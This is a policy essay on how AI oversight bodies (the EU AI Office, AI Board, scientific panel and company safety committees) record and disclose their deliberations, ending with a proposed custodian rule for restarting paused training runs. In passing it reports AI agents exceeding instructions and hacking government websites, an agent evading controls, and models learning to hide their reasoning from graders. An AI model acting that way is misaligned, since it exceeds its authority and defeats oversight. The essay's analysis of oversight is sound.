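Officials who settle matters by talking need a duty to create a record, because better archiving cannot preserve what nobody wrote down. American law requires agency heads to document their agencies' decisions and essential transactions, and the EU court derived a similar duty from the right of access. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers only information already recorded. The duty is easiest to enforce when it is tied to an event outsiders can see, such as a signed contract. It would also have helped at the Davis-Besse reactor, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff did not fully justify their decision in writing until about a year later. But officials can satisfy the duty with a bland note, so it does little for candour.

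Automatic capture, in which the agency's system copies every message as it is sent, guards against forgetfulness, broken phones and self-interested judgements about what is important. It would probably have saved both Gensler's texts and von der Leyen's. The Commission objects that it cannot register and keep everything it produces, but it could store messages for a few years without registering them as permanent records, roughly as the Ombudsman proposed for leaders' texts.

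An agency can capture records only on devices and applications that it controls. The SEC's ban on texting may therefore have made record-keeping worse, because the replacement application works only between SEC phones. The National Archives has long warned that officials may turn to personal accounts if their agency does not give them suitable tools.

Penalties address deliberate evasion but do little about bad software. In Britain it is a crime to destroy a record in order to block a request already made. An official who sets messages to vanish after a week will rarely break this law, since nobody has to delete anything once the request arrives. Fines like the SEC's give a private firm a reason to police its staff, but fining a public agency mostly moves taxpayers' money around, so a penalty probably has to fall on the individual official. If that penalty is severe, though, cautious officials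 may telephone instead of writing, and have the kind of serial private conversations that the Sunshine Act already encourages among commissioners.

None of these remedies makes officials less afraid that others will read what they write. A long publication lag might reduce that fear if the agency recorded everything immediately but kept frank advice confidential for several years. Officials would have to believe that the protection would last, and FOMC members learned in 1993 that such an assurance can fail quickly.

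## What AI oversight bodies disclose and what an AI custodian should disclose

The European Union has written detailed public rules for the bodies that oversee AI, but these rules cover the bodies' conclusions much better than the arguments behind them. The companies that build the most advanced models have made looser promises about their own oversight committees.

### The EU's AI Office, AI Board and scientific panel

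The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against companies that make general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It is a government department rather than a committee, so it has no votes or formal dissents to publish.

Much of what the Office learns reaches it privately. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about hacking by their models before the public knew. Employees and contractors can report violations anonymously through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, four weeks after its enforcement powers began. Some concerned the safety and security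 of models, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission did not publicly identify the companies that received those requests.

Companies may well be more open with a regulator that keeps their answers private. But if the Office became too lenient with them, outsiders would see only that it had taken no formal action, which could equally mean that the companies had complied.

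The AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states and advises the European Commission on how to apply the Act. It decides by consensus where it can and otherwise by simple majority, under the rules it adopted (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024). The AI Office drafts minutes that summarise the discussion, sends them to members within thirty days and publishes them after removing anything confidential. The Commission posts them in its register of expert groups.

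The AI Board's minutes rarely attribute views to particular members. The European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), the minutes for 24 March 2025, records that "several" members wanted longer consultation periods and "several" supported a new sub-group, but does not identify them by name or country. One member, also unnamed, made suggestions about the level of detail in the minutes. The Board agreed that members who want their position in the minutes must say so while they are speaking.

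Attribution on request gives readers a poor sample of the disagreement. A representative has much more reason to ask for it when he wants to show his government that he defended its interests than when he has doubts about a popular proposal. The European Commission's news summaries contain even less. *Seventh AI Board meeting*, for example, reports that the Board heard a presentation on labelling AI-generated content, followed by questions and answers.

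The Board can also vote in writing, in which case a member who does not reply counts as agreeing under its rules. Fourteen of the 27 votes make a majority, so a document could pass with thirteen objections and no replies in favour. Outsiders would need to see the individual replies to tell which members supported a document and which did not respond. Anyone can request the Board's documents under an EU access law, but the documents will not show members' names if nobody recorded them.

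The scientific panel has more in common with an AI custodian, because its experts can warn the AI Office about serious risks from particular models. It has sixty members, none of whom may work for a company that provides such models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the panel's secretariat to publish the members' names, careers and interests, the panel's rules of procedure, and its opinions and recommendations. The secretariat can withhold an opinion that would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The regulation does not list minutes, votes or dissents among the things the secretariat must publish.

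This matters most for the panel's formal warning, called a qualified alert, which needs the support of at least 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and closes the alert if it decides not to. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the alert, the vote or the reasons for closing it. The public might never learn that the panel had voted on whether a model was dangerous and split 30 to 30. A minority has one possible way onto the public record. Three members can ask the chair for a hearing with companies and other interested parties. The chair can refuse, but if the hearing takes place, the secretariat must publish the conclusions.

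Most of the panel may also have to vote without seeing the evidence. When the Office obtains documents from a developer for one of the panel's tasks, it gives access only to the expert leading the task and two contributors, so the other 57 members depend on what those three tell them.

On 9 October 2026 the European Commission's scientific panel on AI held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. *AI Scientific Panel*, a Commission page updated on 5 November, lists these topics but gives no conclusions. Publishing how each expert voted would tell outsiders more, but it could also make the experts cautious, because the Commission, whose AI Office they advise, decides whether to renew their two-year terms.

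### Committees inside the companies

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help hold the company to its charter's commitment to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of the company's directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

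Outsiders can follow who Anthropic's trustees are. When Tino Cuéllar joined, for example, the company also reported that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had finished their terms. Such notices show who now has the power to elect directors, but not what the trustees argued about or whether anyone who left had objected to something.

AI Lab Watch's undated critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argues that Anthropic has not published the details of the Trust and that stockholders can apparently overrule or abolish it. If so, minutes of the trustees' discussions would have limited use, because readers would not know what the trustees could do if they disagreed with the company.

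OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more concrete power. According to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent board committee that could delay a model's release until the model met safety criteria. But a model can also do harm during training, which delaying its release would not prevent.

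OpenAI had trouble at both stages in September 2026. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. A week later it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The public learned what OpenAI decided and why, but Beaumont's report does not mention the committee, so it leaves open who made the decision and whether anyone disagreed.

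In the same month, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) require reports to the board committee but not to the public. If an auditor found a serious fault and the committee split over how to respond, those commitments would not require anyone to disclose the disagreement.

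The table compares what the EU rules and the quoted commitments require these bodies to publish.

| | EU AI Board | EU scientific panel | Committees and auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | No duty to show how each member voted | No duty | No duty |
| Reasons | Summary of the discussion in the minutes | In opinions and recommendations, unless confidential | No duty |
| Dissents | A member's position, if the member asks | No duty | No duty |
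| Minutes | Yes, with confidential parts removed | No duty | No duty |
| Lag | Thirty days to reach members, no deadline for publication | "Without undue delay" for opinions | None set |

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of increasingly powerful models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

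That condition reflects an argument about competition. If one company stops while equally advanced rivals continue, the dangerous models still arrive at about the same time, and the company that stopped has less influence over how people build and use them. A pause helps only if the company is far enough ahead to use the extra time or the others stop too.

The objection is that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Pausing hurts most when rivals are close, which is when the new condition removes the commitment. The condition also gives the company a reason to see its lead as small, and outsiders cannot easily check how advanced its rivals' unreleased models are. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company with close competitors can still stop training, though not that it can sustain a long pause.

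Outsiders can settle some of this by comparing the old and new policies, which show that the commitment became weaker, when that happened, and that the decision to pause now depends partly on other companies' progress. They can also argue about whether this is compatible with developing AI responsibly. Publication has already helped, because a company that had never published its pledge could have abandoned it without outsiders noticing.

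The published texts cannot show how the company reached its decision, because different deliberations could have led to the same policy and the same explanation. If the directors had studied the question for months and concluded that pausing alone never reduces risk, whatever model came next, they would have changed their minds about strategy. If they had removed the pledge because staff warned them that the next model would probably trigger it, the change would look much more like mission drift.

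A dated record of the deliberation would help tell them apart. It would show whether anyone already expected a pause when the proposal first appeared, and what evidence the directors had about their competitors. It would also show whether someone suggested a smaller change, such as letting the trustees suspend the pledge for six months at a time, and why the others rejected it. Minutes written with later readers in mind might leave out the commercial motives, so an investigator would also want the forecasts and emails from the months before.

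### Arguments for secrecy and for openness

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a particular danger in AI because the companies hold most of the evidence. A custodian will often need a developer's engineers to explain what a model did. If the meetings are closed, those engineers will still hear many of the members' doubts, but the public will hear none.

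Publishing the discussion would reduce that imbalance, but it would also show the company's lobbyists which members to try to persuade. Kirkland and Harden found that American states with open legislatures had more organised interest groups, but their citizens were no better informed. A public log of every contact between members and the developer would expose much of the risk of capture without showing the company what each member is unsure about.

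Dangerous technical detail is a better reason for secrecy. Members deciding whether a training run is safe may need to discuss how an agent got past its controls and which of its actions nobody noticed. An attacker could copy the method. Developers also train models on public text, so a published account of how investigators catch a misbehaving model could end up in a later model's training data.

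Methods can be withheld when publishing them would be dangerous, but members' reasons seldom depend on them. A member can say that a test was too short to show whether an agent would try to escape again without explaining how it escaped before. If staff keep the methods in a separate technical file, they can publish the argument and withhold only the file. Someone other than the developer should decide what belongs in the file, because a developer could hide embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous.

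Decisions about training runs could also move share prices. Google's parent, Meta and Nvidia are listed, and anyone who learned early that a regulator was about to stop or release a large run could profit. The Federal Reserve has had this problem with leaks for decades. This is a reason to announce decisions within hours and outside trading hours, but it doesn't justify keeping the arguments secret once investors know the result.

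A full record could show a rival government how advanced a country's models are and how much risk its regulator will accept. The EU's exception for "strategic interests" seems broad enough to cover this. But a government that keeps everything secret cannot easily prove its restraint. If one country says it has halted a dangerous run, others have little reason to do the same unless they can check. They would need to know the terms of the halt and have a way to verify it, which is different from knowing which member of the regulator argued for what.

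The last three objections concern particular facts or a short period around a decision. The fear that members will stop speaking freely is the only objection to publishing the discussion as a whole.

### How much can change before a transcript appears

The usual answer to that fear is a long delay before publication, which works badly in a field that changes this fast. Suppose the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. Over a five-year delay, it would double fifteen times, growing by a factor of 32,768. If the systems that members discussed could do a one-hour task, the systems in use when the transcript appeared could do one that takes a person about sixteen working years.

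Nobody should rely on a trend to continue for five years. But even if each doubling took eight months, the increase over that period would be about 181-fold. At the faster rate, the increase would be eightfold over a one-year lag and about 19% over a thirty-day lag.

A transcript published after five years can still affect members' reputations and help historians, but it comes too late to correct much. If a custodian wrongly assumed in its first year that a kind of test was reliable, it could have relied on that assumption in dozens of decisions before an outside expert read the discussion and noticed the mistake. By the time such a transcript came out, experts who had served on the EU's panel from the start would have finished two terms.

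Shortening the publication lag for everyone has a drawback, because a member's worry about a foolish remark lasts as long as their career. But lengthening it may not make members much more candid. At the Federal Reserve, newer members asked fewer questions after 1993, even though the public would not read those questions for at least five years. That evidence has weaknesses, but it suggests that a delay does little to reassure members who dislike being read.

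It seems better to disclose different things to different people. A few people outside the body could hear the private discussion almost immediately, while the public would quickly get the decision, the votes and the reasons.

### A rule for restarting a paused training run

OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont. The statement does not specify who has to be confident or what evidence would be enough. Suppose a law gave this decision to a custodian with seven members, each serving a single long term with protection from dismissal.

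The run stays paused unless five members vote to resume it. In the Zurich experiment, publicity made committees that needed agreement for a change more likely to keep the status quo, both when that was the right decision and when it was the wrong one. Here, that would mean keeping some safe runs paused. That is better than resuming a dangerous run if such a run could do far more harm than a delay, although a custodian that refused too often might drive training to countries without one.

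All seven members receive the whole file, including the technical part, so nobody has to rely on a colleague's account of it. Before discussing it, each member writes a provisional vote and a short reason, which the secretary seals. The developer presents its case, answers questions and leaves. The members and a few staff then meet privately for what Warsh called inquiry, in which they can think aloud. Two days later the members meet again to state their positions and vote.

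| Record | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, any conditions, and named votes | Everyone | Same day |
| Members' contacts with the developer | Everyone | Same day |
| Each member's signed reasons, including dissents | Everyone | Within three working days |
| Summary of the private session, without names | Everyone | Within thirty days |
| Transcript of the final session, without technical methods | Everyone | After one year |
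| Provisional votes, recording of the private session, and log of talks between members | Inspector and two legislators | From the next day |
| Technical file | Inspector and security-cleared experts | From the next day |

Members sign their reasons because names help outsiders trace drift. Dissenters need only a few days because they have already stated their case in the final session.

Unlike the Bank of England, the custodian would record its private session, so that somebody could check the summary. The law would set no date for releasing the recording, but a court or a public inquiry could open it after a serious accident. Knowing this, some members would choose their words more carefully. But their remarks would become public only if something had gone badly wrong, when the public has the strongest claim to hear them. The law should include these limits, so that members don't have to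 rely on an informal promise.

The legislature appoints the inspector, who works outside the custodian and serves one fixed term. Within sixty days of each decision, the inspector publishes a finding on whether the members' reasons and the summary fairly reflect the private discussion. The finding can reveal that members discussed an objection and left it out, but not who raised it. Sixty days is half the doubling time given above, so lawmakers could still act before many more decisions followed. Because an inspector could grow too close to the custodian, one legislator from the government's side and one from the opposition have the same access.

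A few confidential listeners may inhibit members less than the public would, as Warsh's review of the Bank of England's tapes weakly suggests. But members of an AI custodian might fear a hostile legislator more than MPC members feared Warsh, a former central banker.

Suppose that five members provisionally favour resuming a run, enough to approve it. In the private session, the newest member asks whether the developer has tried its new safeguard on runs as long as the one that went wrong. It has not, so two of the five change their minds, and the final vote is three in favour and four against. The public learns the same day how everyone voted, and within three days that the missing test was the deciding reason. The inspector also learns that a question changed the result. If the custodian approves a similar run two years later without the longer test, the public can compare the two sets of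 reasons, and the inspector can hear whether anyone mentioned the test.

The rule still has the problem that Prat identified, since nobody may ever find out whether a refusal prevented a disaster. Forecasts would help a little. Along with a provisional vote, each member could write down the probability that the developer will report another unauthorised intrusion within ninety days if the run resumes. The member's score is

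(p − x)²

where p is the forecast, and x is 1 if an intrusion happens and 0 if it does not. Low scores are good. If an intrusion happens, a member who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81, while one who gave it 40% scores 0.36. Members get the best expected score by writing down what they really believe. The custodian could publish each member's average after ten or more forecasts, which would give outsiders something better than confidence or eloquence to judge members by.

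But members who wanted the best score in the group might exaggerate, because an extreme forecast is more likely to win even if it makes the average score worse. Nobody can score a forecast about a run that stays paused, so the scores could show that the custodian underestimates risks in the runs it approves, but not that it refuses too many.

### Signs that members have moved the debate

Members might still settle the matter by telephone before the private session, and the sealed provisional votes could help reveal this. If each of the seven independently had a 70% chance of favouring a run, they would all agree before any discussion only about 8% of the time. Real members will agree more often than that, because they read the same file and some cases will be easy. The inspector should therefore check whether unanimous provisional votes become much more common without the cases seeming any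 easier, since that would probably mean members were talking beforehand.

Members who had already argued elsewhere would also ask fewer questions in the private session, finish sooner and seldom change their votes between the provisional and final stages. But members may ask fewer questions because they are experienced or because they are afraid. If questions fall while contact logs show more private talks, the more likely explanation is that debate has moved into those talks. If both fall, members may be keeping their doubts to themselves.

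Another clue is a signed reason that answers an objection nobody raised in either session. Its author may have come up with the objection independently, but the inspector can ask where it came from. It would also be a warning sign if the custodian often decided difficult cases by written vote, especially if it copied the AI Board's rule that silence counts as agreement.

The rule should allow private talks but require members to log the date and participants of any talk about a pending run, and to use only official devices that automatically save their messages. Banning private talks would probably leave members negotiating through their assistants, as happened at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. Members could still hide a conversation by holding it in person, so staff who know about it need a safe way to tell the inspector, such as an anonymous inbox like the one Help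 Net Security describes at the AI Office.

If the custodian is an AI system, inspecting its reasoning raises a related problem. OpenAI says that the graders that score a model's work during training should not see the model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to hide what is driving its behaviour.
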